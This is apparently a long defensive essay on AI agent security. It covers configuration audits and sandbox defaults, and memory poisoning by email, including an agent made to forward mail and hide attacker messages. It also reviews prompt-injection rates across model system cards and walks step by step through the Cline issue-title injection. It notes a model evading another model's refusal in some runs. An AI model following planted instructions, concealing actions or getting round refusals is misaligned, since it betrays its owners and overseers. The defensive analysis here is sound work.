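The most helpful checks concern settings that look stricter than they are. For example, turning off the tools for writing and editing files does not stop an agent from changing files with a shell command. OpenClaw's deny list for commands to connected devices matches only exact command names. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* explains that an entry aimed at the shell text inside such a command has no effect. The audit warns about both problems, which somebody reading the configuration file could easily miss.

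The `--fix` option repairs very little. It changes open group chats to an allowlist of senders and tightens file permissions so that other users of the machine can't read or change sensitive files. It doesn't replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change who can reach the gateway or remove plugins. These limits are reasonable, since a program can't determine whether an owner needs a tool, but the name "fix" may lead owners to expect more. An older edition of OpenClaw's documentation also lists restoring the setting that hides sensitive data in logs. The current edition doesn't list this repair, so owners should check that setting themselves.

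Owners can suppress findings they have decided to accept. The report then includes a notice that it may be incomplete, and nobody can suppress that notice. An agent can also change the suppressions by running a shell command, subject only to the usual approval rules for commands. If those rules let commands run without approval, a deceived agent could hide a finding before the owner next runs the audit.

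### The defaults in the 2026 releases

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as "conservative", which is fair for incoming connections. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. Group chats use an allowlist. The main exception is the container images, which accept outside connections by default and so need a password or token.

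The defaults are much looser about what the agent may do with text it has read. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* confirms that the sandbox is off by default, and TechSpot reported that version 2.0 had left it off. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, written for an earlier release, already described the sandbox as optional and said that tools run on the host machine without it. An agent with the messaging tool can also write to other conversations and other chat services unless the owner restricts it.

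Turning on the sandbox makes a large difference because its defaults are strict. A Docker container gets no network connection, and OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists "none" as the default access to the agent's workspace.

The owner still has to choose which sessions the sandbox covers. The value `all` covers every session, while `non-main` leaves out the agent's main session. Leaving it out can be unsafe even if only the owner uses that session, because the owner may ask the agent to read a stranger's email there, and any command that results will run on the host.

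The `all` setting may not sandbox every chat, because an administrator can exempt a single chat without changing the configuration. The exemption survives a restart, and a reviewer who reads only the configuration would miss it. OpenClaw also lets owners require a sandbox for everyone with a particular role, and administrators cannot exempt sessions covered by that rule.

### One review on paper

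Suppose an owner uses an agent to handle email. The owner has read about attacks through the shell and has already turned off shell commands, the browser and web access. The review starts with a list of what remains:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | This machine only | Outsiders can't connect |
| Unknown chat senders | Pairing code required | Strangers can't give orders by chat |
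| Shell, browser and web tools | Denied | The agent can't run commands or open pages |
| Incoming mail | Passed to the agent | The agent reads whatever anybody sends |
| Private files | Reading allowed | The agent can look up contracts and invoices |
| Messages | Sending allowed, any recipient | The agent can reply for the owner |

Each value is defensible on its own, but the last three together allow one email to cause a leak. A stranger might send an email asking for a copy of a contract. If the model treats the request as an instruction, it opens the contract with the file tool and sends the text to the stranger with the messaging tool. The harness allows both calls because the owner has permitted those tools. Willison described this combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out after EchoLeak.

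The audit would probably not report this problem, because most of its checks for dangerous combinations apply only when there is an open chat or group, and this owner has none. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* does warn that emails and documents can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent.

The owner can break the combination by denying the agent the messaging tool. The agent then writes drafts, and the owner sends them. A planted request may still deceive the model into opening the contract, but no permitted tool can send its text out, however the email is worded. The Rule of Two, a design guideline, generalises this step by advising against giving an unsupervised agent all three abilities at once.

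This change is somewhat less convenient for the owner and doesn't prevent every kind of harm, since a deceived agent could still put a false figure in a draft. But other changes that look as good don't stop the leak. For example, restricting the agent to the current conversation wouldn't help if that conversation is with the attacker.

OpenClaw recommends a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read access, to summarise untrusted mail for the main agent. This can work, but the owner has to check two more settings. First, OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each message its own session, which keeps conversations apart but doesn't change the agent's permissions, so the reader needs its own restrictions. Second, agents can message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. In Claude Code's list of network domains, by contrast, an empty list is supposed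 to block everything, so a reviewer has to know what an empty list means in each product.

Even when the list is filled in correctly, the reader still passes its summary to the main agent. If the summary includes the stranger's request, the main agent may act on it.

### Correct settings that did not work

A review of settings assumes that the program applies them as documented. Claude Code did not do so when it skipped a deny rule on long command lines, or when it treated an empty list of permitted domains as permission to connect anywhere. An automated audit would have missed both faults as easily as a human reviewer, unless its developers already knew about them, because it also relies on what the documentation says each setting does.

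A behavioural test can find such faults. The owner tries the forbidden action and checks whether the program refuses it. To test the deny rule, the owner forbids a harmless command, then tries it alone and at the end of a very long line. To test the sandbox, the owner tries to reach a site that isn't permitted. The sandbox test has to use the owner's real list of permitted domains, because Claude Code's sandbox worked with one permitted domain and failed with none.

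The test result can be misleading. If the model doesn't attempt the action, the harness isn't tested, so the owner needs to check the log to confirm that the model made the call and the harness rejected it. A failed connection may only mean that the network is down, which the owner can rule out by also trying a permitted site. The owner should also run the test in the mode the agent normally uses, because an unattended job may handle the same rule differently.

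OpenClaw's developers advise running the audit after any change to the configuration and before exposing the agent to a network. Owners should also run a behavioural test after every update, including automatic ones, because new code can change what an old setting does. A separate command, `openclaw policy`, inspects and tests OpenClaw's tool policy. Trying the action itself is still worthwhile, because a policy can be correct while the component that should enforce it isn't running, as happened when Claude Code started without its sandbox.

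The number of attempts needed to test a rule depends on what enforces it. Ordinary code usually gives the same answer to the same input, so one attempt can be enough for each form of the action. If the rule depends on the model, one refusal is weak evidence that it works. Suppose a model follows a certain planted instruction 5 per cent of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, and an owner who saw those ten refusals would conclude that the rule works. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and they test only one wording of the instruction.

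Behavioural tests, like deny lists, cover only the cases that somebody thought of. An owner testing Claude Code's sandbox, for example, would probably not have tried a host name with a null byte in it. The tests are best at finding restrictions that never worked at all or that stopped working after an update.

### What an update leaves in place

A patch can stop an attacker from using a flaw again, but it doesn't usually undo what the attacker has already changed. Updating OpenClaw adds the stricter guard on its settings tool, but any settings that a prompt injection caused the model to change before the update remain valid, and the new version will apply them.

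The audit can find some of these, because it reports a separate finding for each option that the developers have marked as dangerous. But an MCP server that an attacker has added may look like any other on the list. To find it, the owner has to compare the current file with a copy saved at the last review and account for every difference.

Excess permissions also remain after updates, because they aren't faults in the program. An owner might connect a file store for one project and forget about it, and a vendor's patch won't fix that. The audit can point to places worth checking. For example, it warns when more than 25 senders on one channel can use the agent's elevated tools, but only the owner can judge whether each sender still needs that access.

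### False memories planted by email

Many personal agents keep notes between sessions so the owner doesn't have to repeat preferences and facts. OpenClaw stores these notes as text files, and its harness loads some of them, such as `MEMORY.md`, into the model's input in later sessions. If the agent copies a false statement from an email into such a file, the statement can affect what the agent does long after the owner has deleted the email.

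In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a single email can do this. Each of their 108 test cases had an inbox of harmless emails plus one from the attacker, a false memory to plant, and a later question meant to reveal the memory's effect. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and gave a different answer in a new session because of the memory.

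Because the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails, using a simplified imitation of an agent that ran on their own machines. A second model scored each attempt on how well the imitation stored the memory and how little it told the user. They used 52 cases for training and the other 56 for testing.

The researchers tested OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and an agent they had built with Anthropic's Claude Code software development kit, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In background mode, the agent checks email on a schedule without a request from the user.

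| Agent | How the agent came to read the mail | False memory stored | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | In the background | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw | User asked | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw | User asked, and wanted to know what the agent did | 67.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK | In the background | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK | User asked | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Code SDK | User asked, and wanted to know what the agent did | 33.9% | 23.2% |

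Asking the agent what it had done made the attack on OpenClaw much easier to notice. The fully hidden attack succeeded in only 1 of 56 cases. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 38 of the 56, and the attack changed its later behaviour in 48.2 per cent. Asking therefore protects a user who reads the answer and then deletes the memory, but it does nothing for background runs, when nobody is there to ask.

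Automated checks also missed many attacks. A detector that examined each incoming email failed to flag about 92 per cent of the attacks. Another, which examined the full record of the agent's actions, missed about 93 per cent on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on the Claude Code SDK agent.

These success rates probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept only those in which the false memory changed the agent's behaviour when inserted directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. They also assumed that the email had already reached the inbox, without modelling spam filters, and used language models to judge the results. But the selection of cases can't explain why the agents stored the memories so often, because it tested only what happened once a memory was in place.

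Simple attacks did far worse. Emails that openly asked the agent to save something and keep quiet about it never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An owner who tests an agent with an obvious planted instruction may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to a trained attacker.

### Reviewing memories, and what memories have changed

Patrick Walsh of IronCore Labs, a security vendor, reached a similar result by hand in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*. He tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 in April 2026. His direct attacks by email failed, and the agent often told the user that a message looked suspicious. But it copied parts of those messages into its daily notes without the warnings.

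Walsh then sent emails over several days claiming that the attacker's address was the owner's second account. He rarely needed more than four emails to establish a "fact". Once the claim had reached the files that OpenClaw loads into every session, he could give the agent orders from that address. The agent edited the script that fetched the owner's mail so that it forwarded new messages to the attacker. It also changed its own instructions so that the hourly summary left out the attacker's emails.

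He had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, because he read the agent's logs and corrected his instructions when the first attempts failed. The hourly summaries also gave the owner a chance to notice the early emails. But Walsh, playing the owner, just deleted them and felt that he had dealt with the problem, even though their contents were still in the daily notes.

The altered script would keep forwarding the mail even if the owner found and deleted the false memory. A review after an attack therefore has to include scheduled tasks and scripts as well as settings and memories. TechSpot reports that in version 2.0 of OpenClaw, one-time approvals expire when an automation's behaviour changes, which may help, but only with automations that needed approval in the first place.

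OpenClaw's audit checks whether other users of the machine can read or change the agent's stored files. Its published list of findings, which the developers don't claim is complete, includes none about the contents of the memory files, so the owner has to read those files to check them.

False memories can be hard to recognise, though. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker's email claimed that the company copies all outgoing mail to an outside archive for audits. The agent saved this claim to memory with three genuine facts from the same inbox. When the user later asked it to write to a colleague, it added the archive as a hidden recipient. A monitoring program had checked the memory before the agent saved it, but allowed it because the reason sounded plausible.

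The monitor had no way to determine whether the company had such an archive. Walsh points out that a model also can't determine whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the owner. A company employee might know at once, but only if they see the sentence.

Walsh recommends keeping the memory files under version control, which records every change, so the owner only has to read what is new since the last review. Entries that name an address, grant somebody trust or describe a standing rule need the most attention, because they can change what the agent does in many later tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that some agents store memories in databases that people can't easily read, and that even text files become too long to check by hand after weeks of use.

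Walsh also advises making files read-only unless the agent needs to change them. In his test, this could have protected the mail script even after the false memory was in place. Memory files are harder to protect this way, since an agent that can't write to them can't remember anything new. He suggests that developers hold new memories in a queue until the user approves them.

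## Retraining the model to resist injected instructions

Denying an agent a tool limits the damage when somebody deceives its model. Developers also try to make the model harder to deceive by training it on attacks, a method called adversarial training. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it built to write such attacks, and credited it with making the new GPT-5.6 models much more resistant to prompt injection.

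Human testers attack OpenAI's models before release, a practice called red-teaming. But they work too slowly to supply the number and variety of attacks that training needs.

### How the attacker and its targets train each other

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the method as self-play reinforcement learning, in which models compete and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A round goes roughly as follows:

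1. OpenAI sets up a scenario in which an agent has an ordinary task. The scenario specifies which text the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection for that place.
3. The defending model works on its task and reads the injection on the way.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the task.
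5. Training adjusts both models, and they play again.

GPT-Red attacked a varied group of defenders. As they learned to resist its existing attacks, it could earn rewards only by finding new ones. The defenders' rewards must also depend on completing tasks, because a model that refused to read any email would resist every injection but be useless.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections to train GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house so that criminals can't use it.

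A defender learns little from weak attacks, so OpenAI also measured how strong GPT-Red's attacks were. It recreated an arena from a public competition, with scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each made, so part of the gap may come from GPT-Red making more of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on such a competition. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Gray Swan, and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

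GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then used its attacks on the real agent. The attacks got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed. They also got it to order a new item worth more than $100, offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for Vendy when it published these results.

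### What the figures for GPT-5.6 measure

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the system prompt. The cases in earlier sections were mostly indirect injections.

On 3 August, OpenAI added tests of indirect injection to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rates of these attacks as 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for the cheaper Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, the cheapest. Indirect attacks on Sol therefore succeeded roughly 75 times as often as direct ones.

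In these tests, GPT-Red could place only one message as its final attack. OpenAI divided successes by attempts across all its scenarios. As TechRepublic points out, the resulting rate isn't the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI also checked whether Sol had become safer merely by refusing more work, and reports that it had not.

A larger problem is that GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both the training and the test. The test scenarios were new to Sol, so it had learned more than how to handle the particular pages it trained on. But the results don't show how well Sol resists attackers who use different methods.

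Anthropic published some results from Gray Swan's outside tests in July, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent against Sol, so the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol made almost no difference on that test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose what to publish, but OpenAI's own later results from Gray Swan show no lower success rate against Sol.

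Those later results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red method for Astra, the model it released in September, and the new model did much better on every measure:

| Test | Attacker's success against GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacker's success against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
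| Gray Swan, 1,810 indirect attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The Gray Swan row is the most persuasive because GPT-Red didn't write those attacks. It suggests that the training also helps against other attackers, although by a much smaller factor than in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI ran the Gray Swan test on Astra with safeguards on and doesn't state whether Sol had them too, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

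Another test in the Astra card suggests that these rates depend on how a model is tested as well as on the model itself. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, but the instructions were text that a third party had left for the agent to read. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it is far above Sol's other rate of 3.77 per cent.

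### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a model

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI's system cards tested resistance to prompt injection using known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. Yet GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. The day before the GPT-Red announcement, Microsoft had adopted GPT-5.5 as its second mitigation for the Word attack.

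A model trained to resist a fixed list of attacks can still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps changing the attack until it works. The developer has to release the model first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as it stays in use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against prompt injection.

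Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. At first Shade couldn't find any successful attack on Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5 per cent of the scenarios. It had trained on those same scenarios, so it would probably do worse in unfamiliar ones.

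Anthropic's existing automated test also understated the risk to agents that use a web browser. Almost no attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in that test. Anthropic then had professional red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web pages, and used their findings to build a test of 129 environments. Without added safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8 per cent of the environments.

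Anthropic's safeguards made a large difference in the second test. With them on, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 3.9 per cent of the environments. The safeguards include probes, which are small detectors that examine the model's internal activations for signs of an injection.

New attacks soon become a fixed list too, as testers reuse them on later models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with attacks the red-teamers had developed against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks have the same limit because it collected them in competitions before Astra existed. They are harder to resist than the old connector attacks because skilled people wrote them against recent models, but nobody revised them in response to Astra.

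A live contest avoids this problem. For one week, Anthropic and Gray Swan offered expert red-teamers prizes for attacks on several companies' models, without telling them which model was which. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and the older Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Anthropic had turned off its product safeguards for the contest, while its competitors' models ran as customers get them.

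### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's later models improved further. On the Gray Swan test that Schneier on Security quotes, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

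Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports in its summary that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the card. The figures for Opus 5 are therefore a rough ceiling for Opus 5.5 on any test that both models took. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the new model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card's wording allows for tests on which nothing improved, and a browser test that Opus 5 had already passed without a failure could hardly have shown a gain.

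The card's summary also reports tests of Opus 5.5 as a coding agent and in control of a computer, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also says that, at least in some settings, the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. A model can resist a stranger's hidden text and still obey a user who openly asks for something harmful, so the injection results offer little reassurance to an owner worried about a stolen account or a dishonest employee.

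The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 8.5 per cent for Astra both come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but Opus 5 was tested on Anthropic's set of attacks and Astra on OpenAI's. Sol, the only model with a published figure on both sets, scored 20.0 per cent on Anthropic's and 27.0 per cent on OpenAI's. Opus 5 would probably still do better than Astra on the same set, but by a smaller margin.

### A low success rate and a patient attacker

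Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, which is what Gray Swan measured for a single attempt on Opus 4.8. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. An attempt then fails with probability 0.995, and 1,000 attempts all fail with probability 0.995 to the thousandth power, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

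1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

The attacker has an even chance after only 139 attempts. The same calculation for other rates gives the following:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

If training cuts the success rate of injections to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be enough protection when each attempt is slow or likely to attract attention. It helps much less when each attempt is an email that costs almost nothing to send.

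But real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time in 10 attempts and 99 per cent in 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 per cent and 63 per cent.

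The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a test might have 100 scenarios, with attacks succeeding half the time on one and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent, as before. But after 1,000 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 1 per cent of the scenarios, and more attempts won't raise that figure.

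Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 controlling a computer came close to this. Shade succeeded in 0.46 per cent of attempts, from which the formula predicts success in 60 per cent of scenarios after 200 attempts, but it succeeded in only one of the 14. If it tried each scenario equally often, it succeeded about 6 per cent of the time in that one. The average therefore overstated the risk in 13 scenarios and greatly understated it in the other. Owners rarely know which kind of scenario their own agent resembles.

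In other situations, the formula's estimate is too low. GPT-Red uses a model's responses to revise its next attempt, so its hundredth try should be better than its first. A vendor's monitoring limits this improvement if it detects the early failures and blocks the sender.

An email sent to 1,000 companies that use the same model in a similar setup may fail at nearly all of them or succeed at a large share, because the attempts aren't independent. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.8 card that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker can also perfect the wording in private on their own copy of the product, as GPT-Red did with the simulated Vendy, and then send the email only once.

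### The same settings with a different model

Retraining can also make a model worse at resisting injections. The best-documented case is the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic published results side by side. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Agent's task | Safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
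|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding | On | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Controlling a computer | Off | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Controlling a computer | On | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Using a browser | Off | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Using a browser | On | 4.2% | 0.5% |

In the card's summary, Anthropic admits that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust but says its safeguards close the gap in practice. That is true of the browser results, where Opus 4.8 did better anyway, but not of computer control, where attacks on Opus 4.8 still succeeded about eight times as often with safeguards on. That test has only 14 scenarios, so the exact ratio means little, but Anthropic should have mentioned a gap this large in the summary.

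The coding results are less clear. With safeguards off, a single attempt was three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. But when given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 57.5 per cent of the scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 60.0 per cent with Opus 4.7, a difference of one scenario in 40.

Anthropic accepted some of this loss deliberately because Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless content for an injection and interrupt the user's work. Anthropic considers this the better balance, though a customer whose agent handles payments might prefer the old one.

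Suppose an owner lets an agent control a computer without asking for approval because only about one in 200 attacks works on Opus 4.7. If the owner switches to Opus 4.8, one in 14 works. The permissions, allowlists and tools stay the same, so a configuration review would find nothing new.

A setting that seems to concern only speed or cost can also change how often attacks succeed, in ways that are hard to predict from its name. With safeguards off, turning off extended thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 17.44 per cent in coding but lowered it from 31.5 to 17.8 per cent in the browser.

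OpenAI has also changed a model without changing its name. On 6 August it gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding agent Codex kept the July version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August update, gives only one injection result for the new version, a score of 1.000 on the old list of connector attacks. OpenAI dropped that list in September because recent models resisted nearly all the attacks on it. The new version may be as resistant as the old one, but a perfect score on that list is poor evidence of this. The GPT-Red results published three days before the August update are for the July version.

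Model updates also change how much effect an owner's written rules have. OpenAI tested agents on deliberately ambiguous office tasks, with and without written instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent with Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent with Astra, which caused little harm without them. In another test, after a second model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Neither test involved planted text, but both show that a rule that works well with one model may need checking with the next.

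A model can get better at resisting injected instructions while getting worse in another respect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on OpenAI's stronger list of attacks through search and function calls, against 0.697 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it still rarely did.

Few published results clearly show injection succeeding more often against a new model than against the one before it. That may be because most updates improve resistance, but developers also keep changing their tests. Anthropic warns against comparing its coding results for Opus 4.8 with those in earlier system cards, because it trained a new attacker in between. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered injection only through known attacks on connectors. Customers can compare the few models that a developer puts in one table,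 but they usually can't track resistance over several years.

### Whether training can cure the weakness

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely, because he considers it structural. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes a similar view.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI did not claim to have solved it when it announced GPT-Red seven months later. The optimism comes more from headlines, such as one in The Decoder suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers.

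The developers have evidence that training works. Within a year, OpenAI's models went from resisting about two-thirds of the known connector attacks to practically all of them. The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and Astra show large gains against attacks from outside the company. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent against Sol. Training can therefore make models much more resistant, even if the weakness is structural.

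But no test of this kind can show that the weakness is gone. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios would be compatible with that result at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they weren't a random sample, and an attacker will look for whatever the test left out.

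The structural argument explains why nobody can offer the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, but not how often attacks will succeed. It is compatible with a success rate of one in ten or one in ten million, and the difference matters enormously to an owner. Ye and colleagues concluded that their smaller models recognised familiar attacks without tracking the source of a text. If the same is true of Astra and Opus 5.5, a new style of attack could undo much of the progress, but the gains should last longer if training on thousands of varied attacks has taught them to track the source. The published success rates don't show which is the case, because either way a model would do well against attacks similar to those in its training.

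OpenAI plans to keep using human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring alongside GPT-Red. It also reports that it kept finding new attacks that could break its existing models as it scaled up the self-play training.

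## When the update itself carries the attack

Vendors deliver retrained models and repaired harnesses as updates, which many products install automatically. Anyone who can publish an update in the vendor's name can run code on the machine of every customer who accepts it. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorized update to Cline, one of the open-source coding agents in Adversa's GuardFall survey, probably with the help of text planted in a public bug report.

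### From a public issue to an unauthorised release

Cline's developers work publicly on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue. On 21 December 2025, they set up an AI agent to sort new issues, using Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could trigger this agent and that it could run shell commands. The title of each issue went directly into the agent's prompt.

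The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's users:

1. The attacker files an issue with instructions in its title. The agent follows them and runs the attacker's code on the temporary machine that GitHub provides for the job.
2. This job can't publish anything or change Cline's source code. But it shares a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that builds Cline's nightly test releases. The attacker's code replaces files in the cache.
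3. The nightly job loads the altered files, so the attacker's code now runs in a job that holds publishing credentials.
4. The attacker copies the credentials. Cline uses them for test releases, but the services that distribute Cline accept them for ordinary releases too.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the planted command in every test. Claude Code was working as Cline had configured it, so there was no fault in the harness for Anthropic to patch. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

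Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline. He received only a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two stores that distribute its editor extension. For npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Its staff then checked npm's management page, which didn't show the exposed token and so listed no active ones. On 10 February Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

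At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The main program was identical to the previous release, but installing the package now also installed OpenClaw. The security vendor StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Likhith puts downloads at roughly 4,000. Deprecation adds a warning but doesn't delete anything, and the file was still on npm the next day, according to *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026).

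The two vendors disagree about how dangerous the release was. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent backdoor with access to credentials. Plate, of Endor Labs, rates the impact as low because the release didn't set up or start OpenClaw's gateway, and an agent that isn't running can't do much. Plate is more convincing about this release, but whoever held the token could just as easily have published malware.

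### Did the planted text lead to the release?

Khan's tests prove that a title could control the sorting agent, and Cline confirms that an outsider published 2.3.0 with a compromised token. Neither fact proves that the outsider obtained the token through the sorting agent. Rizwan says only that an attacker "could" have used that route.

The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind his own public cache-tampering tool can cause. He considered the sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue was dated 28 January, twelve days before Khan published, and its title contained instructions to the agent. The wording closely resembled tests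 Khan had run in a project he had left public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the wording there.

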